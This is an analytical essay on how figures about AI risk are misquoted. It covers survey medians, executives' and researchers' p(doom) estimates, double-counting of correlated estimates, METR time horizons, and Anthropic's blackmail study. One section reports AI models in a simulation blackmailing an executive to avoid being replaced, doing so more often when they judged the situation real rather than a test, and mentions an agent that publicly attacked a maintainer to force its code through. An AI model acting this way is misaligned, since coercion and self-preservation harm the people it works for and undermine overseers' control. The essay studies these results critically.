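Gizmodo's *Researchers Say There's a 5% Chance That AI Will Cause Human Extinction* presented a median as a collective forecast. Researchers did not agree on 5 percent, and half of them gave that number or less. The article also gave a 5 percent chance of AI becoming uncontrollable and wiping out humanity, but the question about losing control had a median of 10 percent. Gizmodo attached the general question's median to the specific question, which was the reverse of Tegmark's mistake.

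The news site Decrypt reported that about 5 percent of researchers saw a high chance of extinction. Decrypt mistook the median probability for a share of respondents, which makes concern look rare. The share who thought disaster likely is a different number. In 2022, for example, 9 percent of respondents gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 50 percent chance.

The error in Decrypt's sentence is harder to catch than an altered number would be, because the 5 percent matches the published result. A fact-checker would have to find out what the 5 percent is a percentage of.

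Articles also exaggerated how much researchers agreed. In a TIME profile of Grace, Pillay (2024) wrote that AI researchers "all agree" on the need to prioritise AI safety research, but Decrypt reported that 70 percent wanted it to have more priority. In the 2022 survey, 69 percent wanted more or much more priority for such research, 20 percent wanted about the same and 11 percent wanted less.

Even Shendruk (2026), in the sceptical article *Stop trusting the extinction math*, writes that nothing since has matched the scale of a 2022 forecasting exercise with 169 participants. The 2023 survey had about 16 times as many respondents, and Shendruk quotes the paper about it a few paragraphs later. She may have meant that the 2022 exercise was more detailed. She also cites the paper as evidence that experts guess no better than anyone else. The passage she quotes warns that AI researchers are not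 accurate forecasters, but it does not compare them with the public.

### The missing 2024 results

AI Impacts ran the survey again in 2024, but the results do not seem to have appeared by December 2026. In July 2025 a forum user asked for recent surveys with similar findings (AlexChalk, 2025, *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?*), and Grace replied that the 2024 results should be out soon. Three months later, she again said in her FAQ that they would be out soon, and a reader has since commented on it to remind her.

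Researchers who need a comparison still use the 2023 answers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) adapted the general extinction question for an audience at Harvard. Before the event, the audience's mean estimate was 50.5 percent, against 16.2 percent for the AI researchers. The paper attributes the gap mostly to self-selection among people who attend an event about existential risk and to the Harvard question, which asked about "unimpeded" AI development and offered ranges instead of a blank space. It also mentions the rapid progress in AI over the two years between the surveys, but without the 2024 results, nobody can tell how much of the gap comes from that progress.

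The delay also means that anyone who quotes 5 percent in late 2026 as what "AI researchers think" is describing opinions from October 2023. The number may still be right, since the medians barely moved between 2016 and 2023 even though AI improved greatly. But the mean for extremely bad outcomes had already risen by 2022.

### Newer surveys ask other questions

Several other teams have surveyed AI researchers since 2023, but their results don't update the extinction figures because they asked different questions. A team at University College London asked more than 4,000 researchers what worried them most about AI. Karanam reported the results in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI? Our survey suggests not*. But a question about the greatest worry can't support that conclusion. Someone who sees a 10 percent chance of extinction might still name misinformation,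 because it is already happening. The answers show that few researchers put extinction first, but not how many think it possible.

AI Impacts' FAQ says that only 4 percent of the people invited to take this survey, the one with the reassuring headline, replied. Grace, who runs the rival survey and so has an interest in the comparison, adds that the London team seems to have excluded about 20 percent of completed surveys and reported no attempt to measure non-response bias. A low response rate does not prove that the answers are unrepresentative, but a critic who dismissed the 2022 survey over a false 4 percent response rate should be at least as wary of this survey.

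Other surveys cover policy. In one reported by Tech Brew (2025), four in ten researchers opposed developing AI as quickly as possible and 29 percent supported it. About half thought AI research would inevitably lead to artificial general intelligence, a system that matches or beats humans at most tasks, but the question gave no date. Researchers may oppose speed because of job losses, energy use or bias, so the four in ten figure doesn't measure how many fear extinction.

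*AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) is easy to misquote for a different reason. It reports interviews with 25 researchers in 2025, 20 of whom named the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent risks. The interviewers chose people who worked at leading AI companies or had published work on AI that improves itself, and they aimed for a range of views. Reporting the result as "eighty percent of AI researchers" would therefore repeat the mistake people made with Gelles's 80 families. The interviews are better evidence of the reasons researchers give than of how many hold each view.

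News reports of a new survey appeared in November 2026. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported that more than half of the researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. This is probably not the missing 2024 survey, whose answers would by then have been two years old, and the result concerns policy rather than the probability of extinction. But "more than half of AI researchers" sounds so similar to "half of AI researchers" that a careless writer could easily merge the two claims.

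The other November report, *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026), put the ESPAI question about extinction or similar disempowerment to 241 language models from 33 developers, not to researchers. It ran each model five times at its default settings and averaged the answers. The 10 percent in the title is the models' estimate, twice the median answer of the 1,321 researchers who were asked the same question in 2023.

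Language models learn from text that probably includes the ESPAI papers, the New York Times essay, Tegmark's article and many repetitions of all three. Their answers may partly reflect how often people have written "10 percent" next to "extinction". The study still shows what answer users are likely to get if they ask a chatbot about the risk. But citing it as independent support for the 2022 claim would be double-counting, since the models may have learned the number from that claim.

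## What happens to the estimates of individual AI researchers and company heads?

Anyone who doubts a retelling of the 2022 survey can look up the question that AI Impacts asked. Personal estimates rarely come with a written question. A company head answers an interviewer on stage, or a researcher replies on social media, and readers have to interpret the number from the few words around it. Dario Amodei gave such an estimate in September 2025, and Evan Hubinger did in September 2026. Both are recent enough to trace from the speaker's own words into the press.

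### Amodei's 25 percent

Amodei runs Anthropic, which makes the Claude language models. At a conference in Washington on September 17, 2025, Jim VandeHei of the news site Axios asked him for his p(doom). Axios' *Amodei on AI* reports that he said he hated the term, then gave "a 25% chance that things go really, really badly" and a 75 percent chance that they go "really, really well".

His quoted answer does not mention extinction or a time span. The two percentages add up to 100, so taken literally, his answer left no chance of a merely disappointing future. He was probably speaking loosely, as people do on stage.

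The same Axios report defines p(doom) as the probability that AI "destroys humanity". Readers who combine this definition with Amodei's answer will conclude that he sees a 25 percent chance of that. That reading is understandable, because VandeHei asked for his p(doom), and Amodei would surely count extinction as things going very badly. But he might also count a permanent dictatorship or a devastating war, and nothing he said shows how he would divide the 25 percent among these outcomes.

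Later articles specified a bad outcome that Anthropic's CEO had left undefined. Royle (2026), in *Google DeepMind chief AI officer warns*, wrote that Anthropic's CEO saw a 25 percent chance of the future going badly, and added "(i.e., our existence)" after "the future". TechRadar's *Anthropic's CEO gives 'a 25% chance things go really, really badly'* (2025) kept his words in the headline but called the outcome a "society-ending disaster" in the text. It also said he meant existential risks, badly misused AI and threats to "societal systems", but quoted nothing from him to support this.

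Others had restated Amodei's earlier estimates in the same way. In July 2023 he told Fortune (2023) that there was a risk, "maybe 10% or 20%, that this will go wrong". By June 2025 the range being quoted was 10 to 25 percent, and Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) used it, together with Elon Musk's estimate, to say that AI's makers see a 1 in 10 or 1 in 5 chance that it "wipes away our species". CryptoSlate's *People deserve to know this threat is coming* calls Amodei's range a chance of extinction. The higher figures in 2025 may mean that he had grown more worried, but "go wrong" and "go really, really badly" may not describe the same outcome.

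One headline made the outcome milder instead. Windows Central's *Anthropic CEO warns of a 25% chance* attached the number to "job losses and security risks". Amodei did discuss job losses at the conference, but as something he expected. Shibu (2025), in *The CEO of a $183 Billion AI Startup Says*, reported that he called AI taking over jobs "likely", and the Windows Central article also reports his warning of double-digit unemployment. The headline therefore understated both the severity of the outcome to which he gave a 25 percent chance and the likelihood of job losses. Further down, the article gave the same 25 percent as the chance of "AI dooming us all". It also extended his forecast about half of *entry-level* white-collar jobs to white-collar jobs in general, a generalisation in Best's sense.

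### Hubinger's "within the next decade"

On September 8, 2026, Jacob Coxon, who had trained models at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, announced on X that he had resigned. He wrote that AI's own developers sincerely think it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Hours later Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals their developers intend), replied that Coxon was correct. In the post, which TechSpot (2026) reproduces, he repeated that AI "could kill all humans" and added, "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade." He also said that the risk from current models was low, and that he was worried about a superintelligence arising from AI that improves itself.

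Coxon gave a deadline but no probability, while Hubinger gave a probability and a later deadline, September 2036. The two statements were easy to merge because both men used the word "decade" and Hubinger began by agreeing with Coxon.

The headline of Chen (2026), *10% Chance AI Kills Us by 2030, Warns Jacob Coxon*, joins Hubinger's number to Coxon's date and attributes both to Coxon. The summary points under it give the two statements separately and correctly. Shendruk, whose article argues that nobody should trust such numbers, quoted Hubinger's sentence exactly but a few lines later described it as the chance "that AI will destroy us by 2030". The News International's *Anthropic researchers warn 'AI could kill all humans'* (2026) made a smaller change. Its text has "within the next decade", but the line under the headline has "within the decade", which many readers will take to mean by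 2030.

Other writers made the reverse mistake and attributed Hubinger's deadline to Coxon. *Anthropic Safety Researcher Quits, Warns AI Could Kill All Humans By 2036* (Leong, 2026) gives the date of Coxon's warning as 2036. *Anthropic Researcher Warns AI ‘Could Kill Us All Within a Decade’* (Williamson, 2026) puts the altered deadline in quotation marks in its headline, although the article quotes Coxon's real words.

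| Version | Who gives the warning | Chance | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coxon's post | Coxon, on behalf of "the people building AI" | None | End of the decade |
| Hubinger's reply | Hubinger | More than 10% | September 2036 |
| Chen's headline | Coxon | 10% | 2030 |
| Shendruk's paraphrase | Hubinger | More than 10% | 2030 |
| Leong's headline | Coxon | None | 2036 |
| Williamson's headline | Coxon | None | Within a decade |

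Changing the deadline changes the estimate substantially. If the yearly risk were constant, a 10 percent risk over ten years would mean about 3.4 percent by the start of 2030. Putting the full 10 percent before 2030 roughly triples the yearly risk, which would bring the ten-year risk to about 27 percent. Hubinger did not say how he spreads the risk over the ten years, so nobody can calculate his figure for 2030.

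Several outlets kept Hubinger's wording. McGreevy (2026), in *Anthropic researcher says AI has over 10% chance to 'kill all humans'*, a Fox Business report, kept "over" and the ten-year period. So did the BBC, whose opening lines are reprinted in Slashdot's *Anthropic Researcher Believes More Than 10% Chance AI 'Could Kill All Humans'* (2026). Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, used the 2030 date only for Coxon's warning and gave Hubinger's estimate correctly in the text. The Rundown AI's *Anthropic exit raises doubts about its safety message* noted that Hubinger's forecast covered a longer period than Coxon's warning.

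Hostile writers were not especially careless with the estimate. Newport's *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay* called the researchers' rhetoric deranged but quoted Hubinger with the deadline intact. Gold (2026), in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, also kept the deadline. Gold objected that people who hear "10%" from a company's head of alignment science assume it is an expert estimate, although no field has a record of predicting such events. Quoting the figure exactly doesn't prevent this, because its authority comes from Hubinger's job title.

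### Smaller changes that make the risk look lower

Some reports of Hubinger's post weakened it. Maxwell (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’*, turned "more than 10 percent" into 10 percent. Hubinger had given only a lower limit, so someone who thinks the chance is 40 percent could truthfully write "more than 10 percent" too. The article's summary also added the condition "without proper safeguards", which Hubinger had not attached to his number. If 10 percent were the risk without safeguards, and there were an even chance that developers adopt safeguards that work, the overall risk would be 5 percent.

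The word "could" caused a subtler problem. Hubinger used it in one sentence and gave his probability in the next, but many headlines combined the two. One was CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (2026), which also left out the time span. Read literally, the combined wording means a 10 percent chance that AI becomes *able* to kill everyone, which is less alarming than a 10 percent chance that it does. Gold's paraphrase, a chance that AI "kills all humans", is closer to what Hubinger must have meant.

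Briefly News' *Shut It Down* (2026) wrongly described Hubinger as a former Anthropic researcher. He still worked there, which matters for judging his motives, because a current employee has more to lose by saying such things and also more reason to present the company as honest.

Several of these articles printed the correct wording on the same page as the altered version, so an attentive reader could catch the change without looking anything up, whereas checking Gelles's 55 percent meant opening his book. But people often share a headline by itself, and Shendruk's readers would have had to notice that a paraphrase did not match a quotation they had just read. Nobody seems to have counted how many outlets changed the deadline and how many kept it.

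### The list

Journalists usually present such estimates in a list. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all*, published the same week, gives 99.99 percent for the AI safety scientist Roman Yampolskiy, about 20 percent for Musk, 10 to 25 percent for Amodei, and 10 to 20 percent for Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate whose work underlies modern AI. The article warns that speakers mean different things by "doom" but doesn't specify what each one meant.

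| Person | Number in lists | Outcome | Time span |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hinton | 10–20% | Human extinction, or "catastrophe" in some reports | 30 years |
| Musk | 20%, or 10–30% | AI "could destroy the world", in Axios' paraphrase | None given |
| Amodei | 25%, or 10–25% | Things go "really, really badly" | None given |
| Hubinger | More than 10% | AI kills all humans | 10 years |
| Yampolskiy | 99.9% or higher | Not stated in the lists | 100 years |

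Hinton's and Hubinger's numbers look similar but cover different periods. If the yearly risk were constant, Hinton's 10 to 20 percent over 30 years would be about 3.5 to 7 percent over ten, well below Hubinger's. Yampolskiy's 99.9 percent over 100 years would be about 50 percent over ten. A constant yearly risk is not realistic, and none of them proposed one, but the calculation shows how much of the apparent agreement or disagreement may come from the different time periods.

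The outcome matters at least as much. In 2023 Paul Christiano, who had led alignment research at OpenAI, put the chance that humanity would irreversibly mess up its future within ten years of building powerful AI at nearly 50 percent, but the chance of an AI takeover at only about 20 percent. Lists generally give him 50 percent. In an online discussion in 2026, Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety group Redwood Research, put the chance of an AI takeover in the next ten years at roughly 35 percent. He mostly agreed with his colleague Ryan Greenblatt that a takeover would lead to literal extinction about a quarter of the time. Multiplying the two gives:

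0.35 × 0.25 ≈ 0.09

Greenblatt's one-in-four estimate allowed up to 300 years after the takeover for extinction to happen, so Shlegeris's figure for extinction by takeover within the decade would be lower than 9 percent. A list of estimates would rank Shlegeris far above Hubinger, but he may well be less worried than Hubinger about the outcome Hubinger described, death from AI within ten years.

Lists also omit the conditions attached to some estimates. Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher who worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, gave 50 percent in October 2026, conditional on someone creating a superintelligence. Hubinger's estimate has no such condition, so it includes the possibility that nobody creates one within his ten years.

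Even the low end of the list is unreliable. Shendruk's table starts with Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, at "more than 0 percent". Lila Ibrahim of Google DeepMind told Royle that the chance was "not zero" and that anything beyond that would be guessing. Statements like these are compatible with 1 percent or 90 percent, but at the top of a column of rising numbers they look like very low estimates, even though the speakers declined to give an estimate.

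The list also mixes dates. In the week of Hubinger's post, one Axios article gave Amodei's estimate as 10 to 25 percent, and another, *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*, gave it as 25 percent. The second article also presents Hinton, Musk and Amodei as having voiced Hubinger's position for years. All three had expressed serious worry, but none had given both Hubinger's outcome and his deadline together.

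### When ten estimates count as one

Suppose someone repaired the list so that ten experts gave a probability for the same outcome over the same period. If all ten said about 15 percent, the strength of that evidence would depend on where their numbers came from, even though ten experts would seem much more convincing than one. If nine had copied the tenth, counting all ten would mean counting the same estimate ten times.

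Most cases lie between copying and complete independence. Statisticians describe them with a correlation r, which here measures how closely the estimators' errors are related. At r = 0 the errors are unrelated, and at r = 1 everyone makes the same error. Each error can be treated as the sum of a shared part and a personal part, where r is the share of the variance that comes from the shared part. Averaging many estimates mostly cancels the personal parts but leaves the shared part unchanged.

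If each of n estimates has the same error variance σ², the variance of their average is:

σ² × (1 + (n − 1)r) ÷ n

An average of m fully independent estimates would have the variance σ² ÷ m. Setting the two equal and solving for m gives the effective number of estimates:

m = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)r)

For ten estimates with r = 0.8, this is 10 ÷ 8.2, or about 1.2.

| Number of estimates | r = 0 | r = 0.2 | r = 0.5 | r = 0.8 |
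|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 2.5 | 1.6 | 1.2 |
| 10 | 10 | 3.6 | 1.8 | 1.2 |
| 59 | 59 | 4.7 | 2.0 | 1.2 |
| No limit | No limit | 5 | 2 | 1.25 |

The last row shows that when experts' errors are correlated, adding more experts soon stops helping. If a single expert's estimate is typically off by 10 percentage points, the average of ten independent experts would be off by about 3 points, and the average of ten experts whose errors are correlated at r = 0.8 would be off by about 9.

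The formula assumes that all the estimates are equally uncertain and that every pair has the same correlation, neither of which is true of real people. No one can measure r for a question like human extinction, since that would require comparing many past estimates with what happened, so the 0.8 is only an illustration. It can't be inferred from how closely the estimates agree either, because ten people with a large shared error will agree as closely as ten people who are all right.

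### Do these people's errors go together?

There is some direct evidence that the estimates depend on one another. In a June 2024 question session at METR, an organisation that tests AI models, Hinton said his own impression was more than 50 percent, but that he lowered it to 10 to 20 percent to allow for the opinions of others. His entry in the list therefore partly reflects other people's views, and a list that also includes those people counts their opinions twice. Shlegeris's figure for extinction similarly depends on Greenblatt's.

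*Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) keeps Hubinger's wording and reports that two more Anthropic researchers, Samuel Marks and Joe Benton, backed Coxon's account. Hubinger's "we" suggests that he was describing a view common inside the company. Agreement among four people at one company is good evidence of what its staff believe, but weaker evidence that the belief is correct, since colleagues hear the same arguments every day and may have persuaded one another.

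Press coverage also repeats estimates. In June 2025 eWeek published a list of AI leaders' estimates in an article that cited the Axios column of the same week. Someone who reads both sees two lists, but Amodei and Musk did not make new estimates for the second. Lichtenberg describes a related process that the economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein call an availability cascade, in which a claim comes to seem more plausible because people keep encountering it. Coxon's post drew more than 100 million views within days, while a similar resignation post by Jan Leike of OpenAI drew 6.1 million in May 2024. A true claim can also gain plausibility through repetition, but the larger audience for Coxon's post is not evidence that its claim is true.

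Small surveys of specialists can hide the same problem. In February 2026 the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a meeting for leaders and prominent thinkers on AI safety and existential risk, surveyed the participants, and 59 agreed to the publication of their answers. Many people in this small field know one another, read the same essays and move between the same few organisations. They are also the people whom journalists ask for a p(doom), so anyone who cites this survey alongside a list of individual estimates may be counting some people twice. If r, the correlation between answers, is 0.5, the 59 answers carry the weight of about two independent ones. AI Impacts surveyed a broader group of authors, though they read many of the same news stories.

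The arithmetic applies to reassuring estimates too. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, has put the risk below 0.01 percent, and the investor Marc Andreessen has put it at zero. Ten sceptics who rely on the same argument, for example that today's methods cannot lead to superintelligence, would be no more independent than ten worried researchers at one company, because if the argument fails, all ten sceptics are wrong.

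### Sharing evidence is not a fault

People who share evidence ought to agree. If ten doctors look at the same X-ray and all see a fracture, the correlation between their opinions is no reason to dismiss them. The tenth opinion shouldn't be treated as new information about the bone, but the first was already good. Correlated estimates are as reliable as the evidence and reasoning behind them, and a high r doesn't measure the quality of either. In the formula, ten estimates at r = 0.8 still count for slightly more than one.

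Adjusting to other people's views can also be sensible. Hinton knows many well-informed people who see less risk than he does, so his 10 to 20 percent may be a better forecast than the 50 percent he reaches on his own. But adding the lower figure to a list that already includes the people who persuaded him partly counts their views twice.

The mistake therefore lies mostly with those who add up the estimates. Unlike the AI researchers, the doctors have a patient who can get a second X-ray, and past fractures show how often doctors read the films correctly. With p(doom), a second opinion usually comes from someone who has seen the same evidence. A partial remedy, suggested by Hinton's two answers, is to ask people first for their own impression and then for their estimate after hearing everyone else's. Lists that combined only the first answers would have less double-counting, although answers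 from people who had read the same essays would still not be independent.

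## What happens to AI test results and outdated forecasts?

People have garbled two of the best-known AI test results, a blackmail rate and a chart of the tasks AI can complete, in much the same way as older statistics. This happened even though AI tests can be repeated and researchers usually publish their methods, which should make the results harder to distort than a remark on a conference stage. Other figures were accurate when people first quoted them but are now out of date.

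### The blackmail scenario

In June 2025 Anthropic published a study of what it calls agentic misalignment, in which an AI system working on its own deliberately chooses a harmful action. Anthropic had already reported that its model Claude Opus 4 blackmailed a supervisor in a simulation. The new study tested 16 models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI and other developers in similar scenarios.

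Each model played "Alex", an assistant that handled email at an invented company and was instructed to serve American interests. From the emails, the model learned that the company was turning to a global strategy, that an executive named Kyle would replace Alex that day with a system that shared the new goals, and that Kyle was having an affair. The researchers deliberately closed off the milder options by having the emails imply that colleagues had already failed to change Kyle's mind, that the chief executive and the board were out of reach, and that Kyle's likely successors agreed with him.

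The researchers ran the scenario 100 times per model and counted the runs that ended in blackmail. They then repeated it without the conflict over goals, so that the model faced only replacement. These are the results for eight of the 16 models:

| Model | Replacement and conflicting goals | Replacement only |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 96% | 86% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96% | 73% |
| Grok 3 Beta | 80% | 51% |
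| GPT-4.1 | 80% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79% | 66% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 65% | 1% |
| GPT-4o | 15% | 0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 0% |

The average blackmail rate across the 16 models in the first version was about 62 percent. When the researchers removed both the threat and the conflict, no model blackmailed anyone.

The rates also depend on the prompts. The researchers repeatedly revised the prompts to make two Claude models more likely to misbehave, so the table is not a fair ranking of developers. Other prompts might have made other models look worse, and a small addition to the prompt raised Llama 4 Maverick's rate from 0 to 12 percent. When the researchers told Claude Opus 4 not to use personal affairs as leverage, its rate fell from 96 to 37 percent, which is still alarming given the direct instruction.

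Anthropic acknowledged that it knew of no such case in real use, and that its tests forced the models to choose between failure and harm, while real situations usually offer other options. It also noted that the prompts mentioned the affair and the replacement close together, which may have led the models to connect them. The company wrote that its research "in no way suggested that models have a penchant for blackmailing people spontaneously".

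These limits suggest that the rates are too high for ordinary use, but another of the study's experiments points the other way. The researchers told Claude Opus 4 that it was either in a test or in real use and asked it to work out which. In 500 runs, it wrote that the situation was real 21.4 percent of the time, and in those runs it blackmailed 55.1 percent of the time. It wrote that it was in a test 64.8 percent of the time, and then blackmailed only 6.5 percent of the time. In the remaining runs it did not commit itself. The runs in which it gave an answer contribute this much to the overall rate:

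0.214 × 0.551 + 0.648 × 0.065 ≈ 0.16

Even if every undecided run had ended in blackmail, the total would be about 30 percent, so the added question lowered the rate considerably. But the model blackmailed most often when it wrote that the stakes were real. Anthropic warns that a model's written reasoning may not reflect how it reaches a decision, so the experiment can't show whether the main figures are too high or too low.

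### How people reported the 96 percent

Some reporting was careful. Fortune (2025) quoted Anthropic's statement that it had forced the models to choose between failure and harm. A month earlier, after the first report about Claude Opus 4, another Fortune (2025) article argued that developers should keep publishing such findings, but that fear-mongering headlines about an evil AI do not help.

The podcast episode title *AI Agents Blackmail Humans 96% of the Time (Agentic Misalignment)* presents the highest rate for any model as the rate for AI agents in general. It does not mention that the rate came from a single invented scenario, and it suggests that real people received the threats.

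The Jerusalem Post mentioned the simulation and the triggers but wrote that the misconduct occurred in "as many as 96% of tested scenarios". The 96 percent refers to repeated runs of one scenario, so this error is a change of denominator in the checklist of lost details. Blackmail in 96 out of 100 different scenarios would be evidence of a far more general tendency.

Tristan Harris, who had helped spread the survey claim about half of AI researchers, discussed the study in a podcast interview in November 2025. According to the transcript on The Singju Post (2025), he said that Anthropic had tested all the leading models and that "all of them" blackmailed between 79 and 96 percent of the time. That is the range for the five models in the study's first chart. Of the full 16, seven scored below 79 percent, including one at zero. Harris also thought xAI's model might have reached 96 percent,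 but it had reached 80. He mentioned that the company in the emails was fictional, but not that the researchers had closed off the alternatives to blackmail.

Anthropic made this mistake easy, because the full chart appears much further down the page.

Rude Vulture's *Google Whistleblower Claims AI Goes Rogue 90% of the Time* goes further, crediting Harris with findings from Anthropic and Palisade Research, another group that tests AI, and merging them into one rate of "rogue" behaviour. The two groups ran different experiments, so the 90 percent has no clear denominator.

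### When the rate fell to zero

Anthropic later ran the test on newer models. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0 percent. In *Anthropic finds answer*, heise reported that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 had a perfect score and that "the problem is now considered solved".

The paper does not support that conclusion. Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 are the only released models that Anthropic trained on scenarios that closely resembled the test. In experiments, such training lowered the test score without reducing misbehaviour on other checks. Sonnet 4.5 scored near zero on blackmail but misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Opus 4.5. Anthropic trained Opus 4.5 and later models in other ways, partly on documents about its principles and stories about AI systems that behave well, so their zero scores are better evidence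 of good behaviour.

Even so, Kutasov and colleagues write that the score doesn't guarantee safety in other situations. The training data for models that Anthropic trained after June 2025 may also have included text about the blackmail scenario, since the study and the news about it were public by then. The researchers did most of their experiments on older models to rule this out.

In a later study of different scenarios, *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) ran each model 20 times per scenario and warned readers not to rank models by the results. They had searched for failures on purpose, and a low rate might only mean that they had not found the wording that would trigger one. In 20 runs, a model that misbehaves 14 percent of the time still has about a 5 percent chance of showing no misbehavior.

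### What a time horizon measures

The most quoted measure of AI progress comes from METR, the testing organisation where Hinton gave his two estimates. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) proposed describing a model by the length of the tasks it can complete, measured by the time people need to do them.

METR first pays skilled professionals to do a set of tasks, mostly in programming, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records their times. For some tasks it relies on estimates instead. It then runs each model several times on every task and fits a curve that predicts the chance of success from the human time. One way to write a curve of this kind is:

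p = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^b)

Here t is the time a task takes a person, b is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the 50 percent time horizon. When t equals h, the formula gives one half, so a model with a two-hour horizon has an even chance of completing a task that takes a person two hours, and a better chance on shorter ones.

A model's time horizon is the task length at which it has an even chance of success, but that chance is an average across tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

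### The hours belong to the human

The hours in a time horizon measure how long a person would need for a task, and AI agents are typically several times faster on the tasks they complete. People often misread the figure as the number of hours an AI can work without supervision. This mistake is common enough that METR corrects it in the first answer of its FAQ.

In the same interview, Harris said that Claude 4.5 could do 30 hours of uninterrupted programming. That is a running time, which can be longer or shorter than the model's time horizon, because a horizon is based on how long tasks take a person. A slow model might run for 30 hours on a job that takes a person five hours, and a fast one might take ten minutes to finish a job that takes a person two hours.

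METR (2026), by one of the 2025 paper's main authors, gives a longer list of corrections. A four-hour horizon does not mean that people can hand over every task that takes them less than four hours, partly because some work is worth automating only if the AI succeeds at least 98 percent of the time. *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, on the site of the AI critic Gary Marcus, argues that a 50 percent success rate is very useful when a person checks the result but a disaster when the result goes straight to a customer.

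Simple arithmetic shows how much depends on checking. Suppose that a task takes a person four hours, that checking the AI's attempt takes one hour and catches every failure, and that the person redoes failed tasks from scratch. The expected time is then:

1 + 0.5 × 4 = 3 hours

The AI saves one hour, not four. If checking takes more than two hours, it saves nothing.

People also leave out the kind of task a result covers. In *The latest AI scaling graph*, Marcus complained that social media posts applied the result to tasks in general, which the paper had not done. METR later found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involve using a computer by sight. If that ratio held for a model with a horizon of 4 hours and 49 minutes on METR's usual tasks, its horizon on these visual tasks would be about three to seven minutes.

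METR estimates Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon at 4 hours and 49 minutes. People who repeat the figure can easily leave out the margin of error, which runs from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes, about 11 times as long. A critic's essay, *How to game the METR plot*, objects that much of the 2025 debate about AI relied on only 14 tasks. METR concedes that it has too few long tasks, and since May 2026 it has warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

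These errors can support opposing views of AI. The Star's *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026) reports that optimists cite the chart as proof that machines will soon match skilled people, while some who worry about AI safety cite it as proof of approaching catastrophe. In his list of myths about the chart, the journalist Derek Thompson quotes Sydney Von Arx of METR as saying that people were reading too much into it. The 50 percent figure can also make AI look weaker than it is if readers conclude that a model fails at half of everything it tries, when it rarely fails on tasks much shorter than its horizon.

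### Figures that went out of date

METR's paper found that time horizons had doubled about every six to seven months. In January 2026, nine months after the paper, its co-author estimated that they had grown about sixfold since publication, which is a doubling every three and a half months. Someone who repeats the original doubling time correctly describes the long-run trend but may understate the recent pace.

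Forecasts by experts go out of date too. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI. They note that several cite the first ESPAI survey, from 2016, for an even chance of human-level AI by 2061. The four papers they name date from 2018 to 2022, when the figure was still current or nearly so. By the time the review appeared, the forecast had moved a long way, as Grace and colleagues show:

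| Year with a 50% chance | 2016 survey | 2022 survey | 2023 survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| Machines can do every occupation better and more cheaply than people | 2136 | 2164 | 2116 |

The review itself therefore uses an outdated forecast, since it gives 2061 and no later date. This barely weakens the review's argument that such forecasts look more precise than they are. But a reader in 2026 would take 2061 as the experts' current forecast for human-level AI, which is 14 years later than the date they gave in 2023.

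The forecast date barely changed in the first six years, then shifted by 13 years in the seventh. A writer who checked it in 2022 had no reason to expect it to change so soon. Academic publishing delays make figures even more outdated. Bareis and colleagues searched for papers in September 2024 and published in January 2026, and the 2023 survey did not appear in a journal until October 2025. If a quantity doubles every six to seven months, a figure published two years after it was measured is 11 to 16 times too low. The same delay would matter little for a figure that changes slowly, such as land ownership.

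The 2047 forecast dates from October 2023, so it may be out of date too. Forecasts don't always move earlier. The newer surveys predicted later dates for 15 of 18 specific tasks from the 2016 survey.

Reassuring statements can go out of date too. In 2025 Anthropic knew of no real case of agentic misalignment. By summer 2026 Lynch and colleagues had described an AI agent that published a personal attack on a software maintainer to pressure him into accepting its code after he had rejected it. They treat the incident as a real-world warning sign.

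Adding the date to an outdated figure can make it accurate again. "In 2016, AI researchers gave an even chance of human-level AI by 2061" will always be a fair summary of that survey. A date would not fix the claim that women make up 70 percent of the world's poor, because no data supported it in any year. Tracing that claim to its source exposes the problem, but a reader who traces the 2061 forecast finds a real survey, accurately quoted, and still has to look for a newer one.

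### What a second test can settle

Anthropic released the code for its blackmail study, so anyone who doubts the 96 percent rate can check it by running the same prompts on Claude Opus 4, as long as the company still offers that model. Someone who runs the prompts on both an old model and a new one can also tell whether a lower rate comes from the model or from a change in the test. The results would still describe only one invented scenario.

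Asking Amodei again for his personal estimate would only produce a newer opinion. If he answered 15 percent, nobody could tell whether his earlier 25 percent had been a mistake or the risk had fallen.

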